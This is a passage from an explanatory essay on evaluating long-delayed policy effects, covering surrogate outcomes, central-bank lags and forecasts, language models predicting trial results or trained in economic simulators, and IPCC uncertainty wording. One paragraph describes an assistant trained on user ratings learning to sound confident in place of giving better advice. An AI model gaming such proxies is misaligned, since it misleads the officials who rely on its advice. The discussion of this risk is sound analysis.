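This estimate is correct only if two assumptions hold in addition to the lottery being fair. The first, called surrogacy, is that the policy affects the late outcome only through the early ones, so a treated and an untreated person with the same early outcomes and background have the same expected late outcome. The second, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in both sets of data.

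Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. Staff in Riverside County urged people to take any job they could find, and a randomised trial there followed participants for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the late Riverside results, estimated the index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California, and checked how much early data they needed.

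| Months of early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

An official who assumed after 18 months that the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year average by more than 80%. The index came within half a point of that average, presumably because early jobs in the other places had often not lasted.

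This is impressive, but the task was fairly easy because the index predicted employment from earlier employment, earnings and welfare receipt, and the nine-year average included the first 18 months. Athey and colleagues also had the late results, which showed that 18 months was long enough. With nine months of data or less, the surrogacy assumption clearly failed. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test even at 18 months, though the discrepancy was small.

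The prediction also depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched later results in several trials. Such an index would be much safer to use for a new job programme than for a housing voucher.

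### When the assumption fails

Suppose that, in other data, each extra point on a test at age 13 goes with $200 more in yearly earnings at age 26. A city evaluates three hypothetical schemes using the test score as its only surrogate for those earnings.

| Scheme | Effect on score | Predicted effect on earnings | Effect the score misses | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | +5 points | +$1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |
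| Housing vouchers | 0 points | $0 | +$1,600 | +$1,600 |
| Drilling for the test | +5 points | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Tutoring affects earnings only through the skills the test measures, so the prediction of earnings from scores is right. The vouchers also help in other ways, perhaps because children meet more adults with steady jobs or get a second chance after teenage trouble, so the city would cancel a successful scheme. Drilling raises scores without teaching the skills that usually come with them, so the city would fund a useless scheme. A larger trial would not correct either mistake, because the city has measured the effect on scores accurately in all three cases.

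Moving to Opportunity resembles the case in the second row. An index based on test scores would have predicted no gain for the young children, and one based on boys' teenage behaviour might have predicted a loss.

College quality was a better surrogate, and it pointed to gains several years before earnings did. Chetty and colleagues rated each young person's college by the average earnings at age 31 of people who had attended it, with a separate average for people not in college. This is close to a surrogate index, although they used it to measure college quality. Among children under 13 at the lottery, the offer of a restricted voucher raised the measure at ages 18 to 20 by an estimated $522 for boys and $819 for girls. It raised their later earnings by an estimated $1,679 and $1,439. The comparison is rough, because these earnings were measured before age 31 and all four estimates are imprecise.

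### Early verdicts on an AI advisor

A developer deciding whether a new version of an assistant gives better long-run advice also has to rely on surrogates, such as scores on short-range forecasts, agreement with experts or users' ratings.

To turn these into a surrogate index, the developer would need older assistants with known scores at both short and long range. No such record exists, because ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. Simulated worlds can provide a substitute, but the link between short-range and long-range skill differed between the two strategy-game studies in the epidemics section, so an estimate based on the first would have been wrong for the second.

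The most useful early signs are probably the intermediate outcomes that lead to the late effect. An advisor on the vouchers could have forecast how many families would use them, how poor their new neighbourhoods would be and, later, how many children would go to college. If these forecasts were badly wrong, the advisor would deserve little trust on earnings. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the policy might also affect earnings in ways that nobody measured. Evaluators can also check immediately whether the advisor identified the groups that nobody has followed for long enough and said when their results are due.

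Rewarding a model for good early signs is riskier than only monitoring those signs. Athey and colleagues give the example of ad clicks, which may predict sales well when the ads are informative. If a company selects ads by clicks, it will end up with clickbait, and clicks will stop predicting sales. Similarly, if a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings of its policy advice, the assistant may learn to sound sure, and the ratings will then be a worse measure of the advice's quality.

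As with rent control, grading too early can reward the wrong answer. Suppose that in 2003 one advisor gave a 50% chance that moving before 13 would raise children's earnings, and another gave 5%. If a trainer had scored the question as "no" after the 2011 evaluation, their Brier scores would have been 0.25 and 0.0025, and training would have favoured the second advisor. After the 2016 study, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.90. The trainer could have avoided this by grading only the claims about adults in 2011 and leaving the question about young children open.

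Athey and colleagues point out that using several surrogates helps, because clickbait gets clicks but doesn't keep people on the website. A developer could also keep some surrogates out of training and use them only for evaluation, so that the model can't learn to produce them directly.

### Language models that predict trial results

An assistant might also predict what a trial will find before anyone runs it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The results came out in 2026, after each model's training data ended, so the models could not recall them. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

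The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 of these questions. For an employment rate near 50%, that is between two and three percentage points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra did well partly because most effects are small, so even always predicting "no effect" is seldom far off. But Astra's mean squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect.

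The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so an official could treat a wide range as a reason to run the trial. Vivalt notes that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast. A mayor's two-sentence description of a housing scheme would give a model much less information.

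Another method, which has models simulate individual participants, has worked less well. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate people in vaccination trials. Without data from the trial itself, the simulated vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and the simulated treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size. Training on a pilot sample improved predictions of individual decisions only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination, and a standard regression on the same answers did about as well. The study concludes that models can reproduce outcomes without learning how an intervention changes them. Vivalt's models forecast the effect directly, but most were also much newer, so it isn't clear whether the method or the models explain the better results.

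Neither study shows how well models predict effects that take decades. Vivalt's sample includes three months of AI help with patent drafting, newspaper subscriptions during an election and a two-year tutoring experiment, but the paper does not report accuracy by length of follow-up. The oldest trial registration in the sample dates from 2018, so few results, if any, can come from ten years after a treatment. An 80% range that works for these trials may be far too narrow for the adult earnings of children who are now eight.

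Moving to Opportunity can't be used to test current models, because their training data includes its long-term results. Evaluators could instead use other long-running trials that will report soon. If a trial enrolled children in 2008 and will report their earnings in 2028, an evaluator can ask a model for a forecast now and grade it in two years. Few trials follow people for that long, so collecting enough questions to measure calibration would take many years, but even a handful would show whether models tend to predict that long-term effects will resemble early ones.

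## Interest rates: deciding when effects take two years or more

Central banks wait less time for results than the twenty years it took in Moving to Opportunity, but they set interest rates about every six weeks, long before they can see what their last decision did. They also publish forecasts and compare them with outcomes, so they have the kind of track record that AI advisors lack.

### From Bank Rate to prices

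The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee aims for 2% inflation by setting Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on commercial banks' deposits. When Bank Rate rises, banks charge more for mortgages and business loans. Households and firms spend less, so firms find it harder to raise prices and workers settle for smaller pay rises. The pound also tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. Some of these steps are slow. A family with a five-year fixed mortgage pays nothing extra until the five years are up, and many employers set pay once a year.

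Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, collected 198 estimates of the lag from 67 studies of 30 countries. The lag is the time from a rate rise of one percentage point until prices are furthest below where they would otherwise have been. Corrected for weaknesses in some studies, the average lag was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19 months. The largest reduction in prices averaged 0.9%. The table gives uncorrected average lags for some of the economies.

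| Economy | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | 10.7 |
| Czech Republic | 14.8 |
| Poland | 18.7 |
| Italy | 26.6 |
| Germany | 33.4 |
| United Kingdom | 40.4 |
| United States | 42.2 |
| Japan | 51.3 |

Havránek and Rusnák link long lags to developed financial systems, where institutions can better protect themselves against surprise rate changes. But the long lags are the least certain. In 98 of the 198 estimates, prices were still falling at the end of the period the study covered, usually five years, so the recorded lag is the length of that period. These estimates average 49 months, compared with 18 for the others. An official should read the British figure of 40 months as "probably years", since it depends partly on how long a period researchers covered.

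The first effects come much sooner. Using daily data, Buda, Carvalho and colleagues found in *Short and Variable Lags* that consumer spending fell within a week of a rate rise, recovered after about three months, and fell again after nine. Lags also change over time. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) finds signs that its rate rises from 2021 to 2023 affected the economy faster than earlier ones, but with a smaller peak effect. Savings that households built up during the pandemic may have made their spending more sensitive to interest rates.

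### Reacting to today's inflation

Suppose a shock raises inflation from 2% to 6%, where it will stay unless the central bank acts. Each point of interest above the normal rate lowers inflation by one point, two years later. One bank looks only at current inflation. Each year it raises its rate by one point for every point inflation is above target, and cuts it by one point for every point inflation is below. Another bank raises its rate by four points at once and then waits.

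| Year | Inflation, reacting bank | Its rate above normal | Inflation, waiting bank | Its rate above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4 | 6% | 4 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 6% | 4 |
| 3 | 2% | 8 | 2% | 4 |
| 4 | −2% | 4 | 2% | 4 |
| 5 | −2% | 0 | 2% | 4 |
| 6 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 4 |
| 7 | 6% | 4 | 2% | 4 |

The reacting bank repeats this cycle forever. In year 2 it sees inflation still at 6% and raises its rate again, as if the first four points had failed. Players in the beer game made the same mistake when they reordered beer that was already on its way. If the bank moved its rate by only half the gap each year, inflation would still fall below the target, but only to 1%, and would then settle near the target.

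The waiting bank succeeds because it correctly expects the shock to last. If the shock had faded by itself after two years, the same four points would have pushed inflation down to −2%. So the decision depends on a forecast. The Bank of England (2024) said in its response to a review of its methods that, because of the lags, the prospects for inflation matter more than its current rate.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee raised Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4% in November 2026. According to that month's *Monetary Policy Report*, inflation was 3.5% in September and will probably reach about 5% by the middle of 2027 because of rising energy prices. A rate rise in November can do little about a peak eight months away, so its main value is its effect on inflation afterwards.

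### Brainard's principle

Even with a good forecast, the bank doesn't know exactly how strongly its rate will work. The American economist William Brainard worked out what this implies in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose inflation is *y* points from its target and the bank applies a dose *x*. Each unit of the dose closes the gap by an uncertain amount with mean *b* and variance *s*². The expected squared miss is

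(*y* − *b* × *x*)² + *s*² × *x*².

The first part shrinks as the dose approaches the amount that should close the gap. The second part grows with the dose, because a larger dose of an unpredictable medicine has a less predictable result. The sum is lowest at

*x* = *b* × *y* / (*b*² + *s*²).

With *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the best dose is 0.8*y*. For a gap of four points, a dose of 3.2 instead of 4 lowers the expected squared miss from 4 to 3.2. The amount of caution depends heavily on *s*. The best dose is 0.99*y* when *s* = 0.1 and 0.5*y* when *s* = 1.

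The formula assumes that the bank acts once, knows *b* and *s*, dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally, and that acting has no drawbacks of its own. It also assumes that the bank is uncertain about the strength of the policy's effect. If the bank instead knows that each unit of the dose removes one point, but the gap is equally likely to be two or six points, the best dose is four units, the same as if the gap were known to be four points.

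Finally, the strength of the policy must be unrelated to the size of the problem. Suppose each unit removes half a point when the gap is two, and one and a half points when the gap is six. Then *b* is still 1 and *s* is still 0.5, but the best dose goes back up to four because the policy is stronger when the gap is larger.

### When doubt is a reason to do more

Doubt about how long inflation will last can justify a stronger response. Suppose inflation is four points above target and the bank can reliably remove *x* points immediately, at a cost to jobs that it counts as *x*². A fixed share of whatever remains carries over from each year to the next. The bank acts once and adds up the squared gaps over five years, so it wants to minimise

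*k* × (4 − *x*)² + *x*²,

where *k* measures how much damage the remaining inflation does over the five years. The best choice is *x* = 4*k* / (*k* + 1).

If half of the remaining inflation carries over each year, *k* is 1.33 and the bank should remove 2.3 points. If instead there is an equal chance that all of it or none of it carries over, the average share is still half, but *k* is either 5 or 1. It averages 3, so the bank should remove 3 points. Five years of high inflation would do so much damage that the chance of a quick end doesn't make up for it.

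Some economists recommend choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example, a bank that follows their advice assumes that all the inflation will last and removes 3.3 points. The same reasoning can cancel Brainard's caution. If each unit of the dose closes the gap by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, a dose of 3.2 could leave inflation 2.4 points too high. A dose of four leaves it at most two points above or below target, so the worst-case planner gives the full dose. The choice depends on which bad outcomes the planner includes, and including a severe recession caused by high rates would favor a smaller dose.

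If an advisor doesn't know how strongly rates will work, it may recommend going about four-fifths of the way, provided it can defend the numbers behind that fraction. But it should not treat every kind of doubt as a reason to wait. Uncertainty about whether inflation will last can be a reason to raise rates further. The advisor should also specify what "less" is measured against. Under Brainard's formula, the bank should change rates by less than the amount expected to close the gap, which may still be far more than it is doing now.

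### The forecast of August 2021

From the 1990s, the Bank of England showed the uncertainty in its inflation forecasts with fan charts, which plot the most likely path of inflation surrounded by bands that show how probable other paths are. In a review the Bank commissioned, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, explained how it made the charts (Bernanke, 2024, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*). Staff began with the errors of forecasts since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee then widened or narrowed the fan, and tilted it if inflation seemed more likely to come in too high than too low.

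In August 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4% that winter and fall back to almost 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. According to the Bank, the typical error of its one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. Anyone who used the earlier errors to judge the uncertainty in 2021 would have been too confident, because they would have been applying that record outside the conditions it covered.

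The Bank attributes about half of the 8.2 points to energy prices, which rose sharply around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On its usual assumptions, higher world export prices account for almost one more point. They may account for another two because firms passed on these costs faster and more fully than usual. Other forecasters did no better, and Bernanke found similar errors at other central banks. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) judged the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by the usual standards of comparison.

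The first miss was therefore probably unavoidable, but the later ones are harder to excuse. From August 2021, the Bank's two-year forecasts were nearly two points too low on average, and surprises in energy prices explain little of this. The Bank suspects that workers demanded higher pay to keep up with prices, and that firms then passed on the cost. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, argue that the Bank could have noticed a run of large errors in the same direction and made its forecasts accurate by correcting for them. They wrote this knowing how the episode ended, so they may overstate how accurate the corrected forecasts would have been. But noticing repeated errors in the same direction doesn't require hindsight, and an AI advisor could do it too if someone kept a record of its forecasts.

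Such records grow slowly. By its 2026 report, the Bank could check only five of the three-year forecasts it had made since August 2021. It had made all five within a year of one another, so they are closer to one test than to five.

### Scenarios instead of fans

Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts. The Committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data, so the bands looked more precise than they were. The Committee could also widen the fan for inflation without changing the one for unemployment, although the two are related. Journalists and investors mostly ignored the charts. Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its past errors, describe the risks in words, and add scenarios showing what would happen if, for example, oil prices rose or inflation lasted longer than expected.

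The fan charts had forecast fairly well. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that those for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. A statistical method did better in some respects, especially on extreme outcomes.

Scenarios are more useful for a decision because they connect a risk to its cause and can show what the Bank would do about it, but they are harder to check. In Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review*, David Aikman points out that one could compare the fan charts' bands with what happened over many years, and asks how anyone could hold the Committee to account for its scenarios. Charles Goodhart, another contributor, thinks that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number is even more arbitrary than drawing the fans. Descriptions of risk in words are also hard to check unless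 each word has a fixed meaning, as in climate assessments.

The Bank accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations in principle. The Committee used to present its forecast as its "best collective judgement", but it now publishes a projection that a majority considers a reasonable baseline, along with more analysis of risks and alternative policies. Bank staff have also begun publishing evaluations of past forecasts.

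In April 2026 the Bank went further and replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest one, energy prices followed the path that markets expected, households cut their spending sharply, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. By November the Bank expected about 5%. This is evidence against the mildest scenario, but it is evidence against the Bank's judgement only if the Bank had called that scenario likely. An assistant advising on rates should therefore give each scenario a probability, so that people can grade the probabilities and still see what each scenario assumes.

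### A language model in six simulated economies

An assistant can't learn to set interest rates by waiting years for each result, so researchers have begun to build simulated economies for it to practise on. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) describes an experiment with six dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) simulators, in which equations describe how households, firms and policymakers respond to one another and to random shocks. Central banks use similar models. The language model in the experiment is a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

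At each turn, the language model receives figures on the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed. It chooses a lever, such as the interest rate or government spending, and how far to move it. The simulator then advances by one period, usually a quarter. Each run has four decisions. The score improves as inflation, output and other variables move closer to their targets, but each action immediately incurs a penalty based on its size.

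Because the penalty for changing rates comes at once and the benefit may take several quarters, a model can do well at first by doing almost nothing. It may then never try the larger rate change that would have worked better in the long run. Dubey and colleagues call this an "inaction ravine". They propose starting some models with examples from a simple rule that does change rates.

They plan to compare two training methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the same economy four times and compares the total scores. If a run beats the average, GRPO makes every decision in it more likely, including any bad ones. If all four runs score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each point how well the rest of the run will go. If the prediction drops after the third decision, PPO can make that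 decision less likely and still make the first more likely. The beer-game researchers dealt with the same problem by scoring each order on the costs that came after it.

Dubey and colleagues expect PPO to do better than GRPO when rewards come late. They cite an earlier study of text-based games in which a small model attempting a harder task succeeded 59% of the time with PPO and 2% with GRPO. With a model almost five times as large, the gap narrowed, with success rates of 72% and 36%. Games are weak evidence about economies, and PPO's advantage might shrink further with the much larger models that people consult.

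The experiment has no results yet for the trained models. The paper's table comparing PPO, GRPO and the untrained model contains only "TBD", and the idea that a model trained in one simulator will succeed in another is still a hypothesis. The researchers have checked that the simulators respond to shocks, and they have scored some hand-picked actions using a loss, where higher is worse.

| Situation | Action | Loss without it | Loss with it |
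|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Rate cut, size 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession | Rate cut, size 0.5 | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation, extra weight on inflation | Rate rise, size 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation, standard weights | Rate rise, size 0.5 | 369 | 378 |
| Rising costs | Rate rise, size 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Four of the five actions made the score worse, although cutting rates in a recession and raising them against inflation are the textbook responses. Dubey and colleagues think that the score covers too short a period to include the benefits. This is plausible, but they have not shown that the same actions score better over a longer period, so these may be bad actions in these simulators. They also infer from the two stagflation rows that whether a rate rise helps can depend on the weights. But the rows also differ in the size of the rise, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

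### Errors that simulators share

An AI trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. For example, Bernanke told MPs that COMPASS, the Bank of England's main economic model, assumed people's long-run expectations of inflation always return to the target, so inflation in the model always comes back to 2% (Treasury Committee, *Bernanke Review of Bank of England Forecasting*, 2024). An assistant trained on COMPASS could learn that patience works against almost any inflation. The Monetary Policy Committee could set the model's prediction aside, and Bernanke didn't know how seriously the Committee had taken it. A trained assistant would have no separate prediction to set aside, because the assumption would have shaped all its advice.

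One reply is to train the assistant in several simulators, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one. This should help with errors that differ between simulators. If one assumes that a rate change takes a year to work and another assumes three, the assistant has to find a policy that does reasonably well in both. This is sensible because the measured lags vary so much.

It helps much less with errors that the simulators have in common. Suppose each of six simulators misjudges the strength of interest rates, with a typical error of 0.5 and so a variance of 0.25. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the six reduces the typical error to 0.2. But if 0.20 of the variance comes from a mistake they all share, the average still has a variance of

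0.20 + 0.05 / 6 = 0.208,

and a typical error of 0.46. The simulators would also appear to agree, because their disagreement reflects only the remaining 0.05. An advisor that used this disagreement as *s*² in Brainard's formula would recommend 95% of the full dose, when the right figure is 83%.

The Bank's record suggests that shared errors are common. Its evaluation compared its forecasts with those of COMPASS and two statistical models that work quite differently. After 2020, all of them erred in a similar direction on inflation and wages. This was partly because nobody foresaw the energy shock, but an assistant trained on all three models would not have foreseen it either.

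Dubey and colleagues' six simulators are probably less varied than that. One extends another, and the simplest has no inflation target. The researchers expect training on several simulators to make the model more robust in a new one, but they acknowledge that it can't remove errors in the simulators. A good result in the sixth simulator after training in the other five would support their expectation, but any errors in the simulators would remain.

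Tests on historical events will help only partly. The planned Covid-19 test compares the simulated results with those of another economic model, so the two could agree and both be wrong. The other test uses real interest-rate surprises from the European Central Bank, but if the language model chooses differently from the bank, a simulator is still needed to estimate what would have happened next.

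The researchers plan to report the results for each simulator separately, including the worst. An assistant could do the same for an official, for example by saying that a rate rise helps in four of six models and hurts in the two where inflation fades by itself. The official would then know which assumption to question before the Committee votes.

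## Climate assessments: stating likelihood and confidence in fixed terms

A government that is slow to cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions cannot undo the delay the way a central bank can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting, because much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries. Advisors on climate policy therefore make claims about distant decades, and they need a way to convey how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary for this. Psychologists have tested how well readers understand it.

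### Steady emissions, rising CO2

Even clear wording fails if the reader misunderstands how CO2 builds up. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave MIT graduate students a short description of the climate, which mentioned that natural processes remove about half as much CO2 as people emit. They then asked the students to sketch the emissions and removal that would make atmospheric CO2 rise gradually from 370 to 400 parts per million and level off by 2100.

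The task requires no climate science. CO2 in the air is a stock, so it levels off only when emissions equal removal. Yet 84% of the students drew paths that broke this rule, and nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removal even after CO2 had stopped rising. Many seem to have assumed that if CO2 levels off, emissions must have levelled off too. Suppose emissions add a steady 4 ppm a year and nature removes 2:

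change per year = 4 − 2 = +2 ppm

CO2 after 50 years = 370 + 50 × 2 = 470 ppm

Emissions have not grown, but CO2 is 100 ppm higher. Emissions would have to fall by half to stop the rise immediately. Removal actually changes as CO2 rises, so 470 ppm is only a rough figure, but CO2 keeps rising as long as emissions exceed removal.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare the students' answers to a belief that a bathtub filled faster than it drains will never overflow. The mistake matters for policy because it makes waiting look safe. Someone who thinks atmospheric CO2 rises and falls with emissions will expect to be able to stop the rise as soon as the harm becomes obvious.

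Few people would make this mistake about a real bathtub, so the students may have understood accumulation but failed to apply it to a graph. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, found that groups did better on a version of the task than individuals, who underestimated the necessary emissions cuts. Discussion seems to help, and an assistant could probably help in the same way by showing an official the two lines of arithmetic above.

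### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules that IPCC authors follow, including a likelihood scale that ties words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
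| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale, confidence, describes how well founded a finding is. A team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It rates agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula determines the level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those ratings.

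Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence is not a probability. For example, the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science gives a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of CO2. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The report assigns high confidence to the lower end of the range and medium confidence to the upper end, so there are firmer grounds for ruling out less than 2°C than for ruling out more than 5°C. An official planning for the worst case needs to know this because the upper end matters more.

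The second scale is needed because lowering a probability from 90% to 80% doesn't show how much the estimate would change with new evidence. Two equal probabilities can respond very differently. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another is bent in an unknown way. The best estimate for heads is 50% in both cases. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the estimate for the first stays close to 50%. For the bent coin it rises to 80%, assuming that every degree of bias was equally plausible beforehand. An official deciding whether to pay for a trial would want to know how much the results could change an advisor's estimate.

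On the first toss, a Brier score can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown, because the forecast for both is 50%. The IPCC's rules separate the two cases by forbidding the use of "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An assistant that followed this rule would not answer "50–50" about a policy that nobody has studied.

Authors must also rate causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. If a city is likely to keep growing, and growth would very likely overload its water supply, the chance of both could be as low as 0.66 × 0.90 = 59%, which is below the 66% minimum for "likely". An assistant's argument about year twenty of a policy often has four or five such steps, each of which sounds probable on its own.

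### What readers understand

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, reports the largest test of the likelihood terms, with 25 samples of people from 24 countries. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. One version of the sentences contained only the terms, and the other also gave the numerical range next to each term.

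One sentence stated that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC uses that term for a probability of at least 90%, but according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70%. They overestimated the probabilities meant by "unlikely" terms, so their estimates generally fell too close to 50%. The pattern was similar across countries and languages.

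The difference between a 90% and a 70% probability can change a decision. Suppose a city can spend $8 million on cooling its hospitals, which would avoid $10 million of harm if heatwaves become more frequent. The expected benefit is $9 million at 90% and $7 million at 70%, so the city should pay only in the first case.

Showing numbers alongside the terms helped, but most readers still misinterpreted them. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. For the most extreme terms, adding the numbers doubled the share of correct interpretations.

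Sixty percent of readers still gave a different probability even though the right one was in front of them. Some may have been stating what they believed about the climate instead of what the authors meant. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that readers' beliefs affect their estimates. If so, better wording has limits, because an official who distrusts the source will discount a numerical probability as well as a verbal one.

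### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisors may leave out their doubts because they expect to lose credibility. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, one on the BBC News website, people read figures such as the number of unemployed people. Some versions gave the figure alone, some added a numerical range, and some stated in words that the figure was uncertain.

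Readers noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range lowered their trust in the figure and its source slightly or not at all, while the verbal statement lowered it more. One possible reason is that a range shows how large the uncertainty is, while "there is some uncertainty" leaves readers to guess.

The experiments used figures about the present that statisticians had measured with a known margin of error. A range for the number of rental homes in 2046 would be much wider and would not be based on such a method, so readers might react differently. But the experiments weaken the usual excuse for leaving the range out.

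### Criticism and revision

Budescu's results reflect badly on the IPCC as well as its readers, since most readers misunderstand its main vocabulary. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message, and recommended always printing the numbers beside the words. In a paper for a 2016 meeting in Oslo (IPCC, 2016), Budescu also proposed letting authors narrow the range when the data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

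Narrower ranges would also make the terms easier to check. "Likely" covers 66 to 100%, so a hundred "likely" findings that all came true would be consistent with the table, although a forecaster who had said 70% each time would have been badly underconfident. The Brier score also depends on which probability "likely" meant. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.45 for 67% and 0.98 for 99%. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by telling authors that a full distribution or a range such as 90–95% is better than any of the terms when there is enough information.

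Other critics doubt that authors use the scales consistently. *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) examined three IPCC special reports and noted that the framework had not changed since 2010 despite earlier criticism. It found that authors were using confidence terms increasingly often and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. A reader can't tell whether "high confidence" in one chapter and "likely" in another reflect different evidence or just differences in how authors use the terms.

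The main defence is that the evidence varies. Physicists can run a climate model thousands of times and compute a probability, but nobody can do that for the effect of a carbon tax on voters. A single scale would force the physicists to discard information or force people studying voters to invent it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also require a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how the author team reached its rating. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well for readers who consult the chapter, but most officials read only the summary.

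The vocabulary works least well for the questions officials care about most. Scientists can project global average temperature much better than extreme rainfall in one river basin, and engineers know more about existing technologies than about new ones. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, tries to adapt the framework to studies of how climate policies have worked, which is closer to what a mayor would ask.

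The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment. The University of East Anglia put the treatment of uncertainty on the agenda of a workshop about the new cycle in July 2023. But the IPCC's (2025) list of twelve topics that cut across the new reports, such as risk assessment and tipping points, did not include the wording of uncertainty. The panel planned to finish the cycle's final report by late 2029. Governments have still not agreed on dates for the three main reports and put off the question again in December 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

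### Trusting an assistant too much

An assistant that summarises an IPCC report has to preserve the stated confidence levels as well as the findings. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 IPCC statements with their confidence levels and asked language models to recover the levels from the text. The best result was 47% correct, and the models overestimated the confidence level of low- and medium-confidence statements. Those models are long out of date, but the test is still useful because evaluators can grade it immediately, even for statements about 2100.

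Users add their own overconfidence to the model's. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When participants saw the model's ordinary explanations, they consistently overestimated its accuracy. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think models know the "calibration gap".

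The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so an answer could begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' trust followed these phrases closely. Participants also became better at judging how accurate the model was and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations also raised their trust, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

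So a few words can correct users' trust, but only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which nobody has been able to check for twenty-year policy claims. If that confidence is a poor guide, "I am somewhat sure" would influence the official just as strongly. The result on length is worrying for the same reason, because a long answer about 2046 may contain more reasoning but no more evidence.

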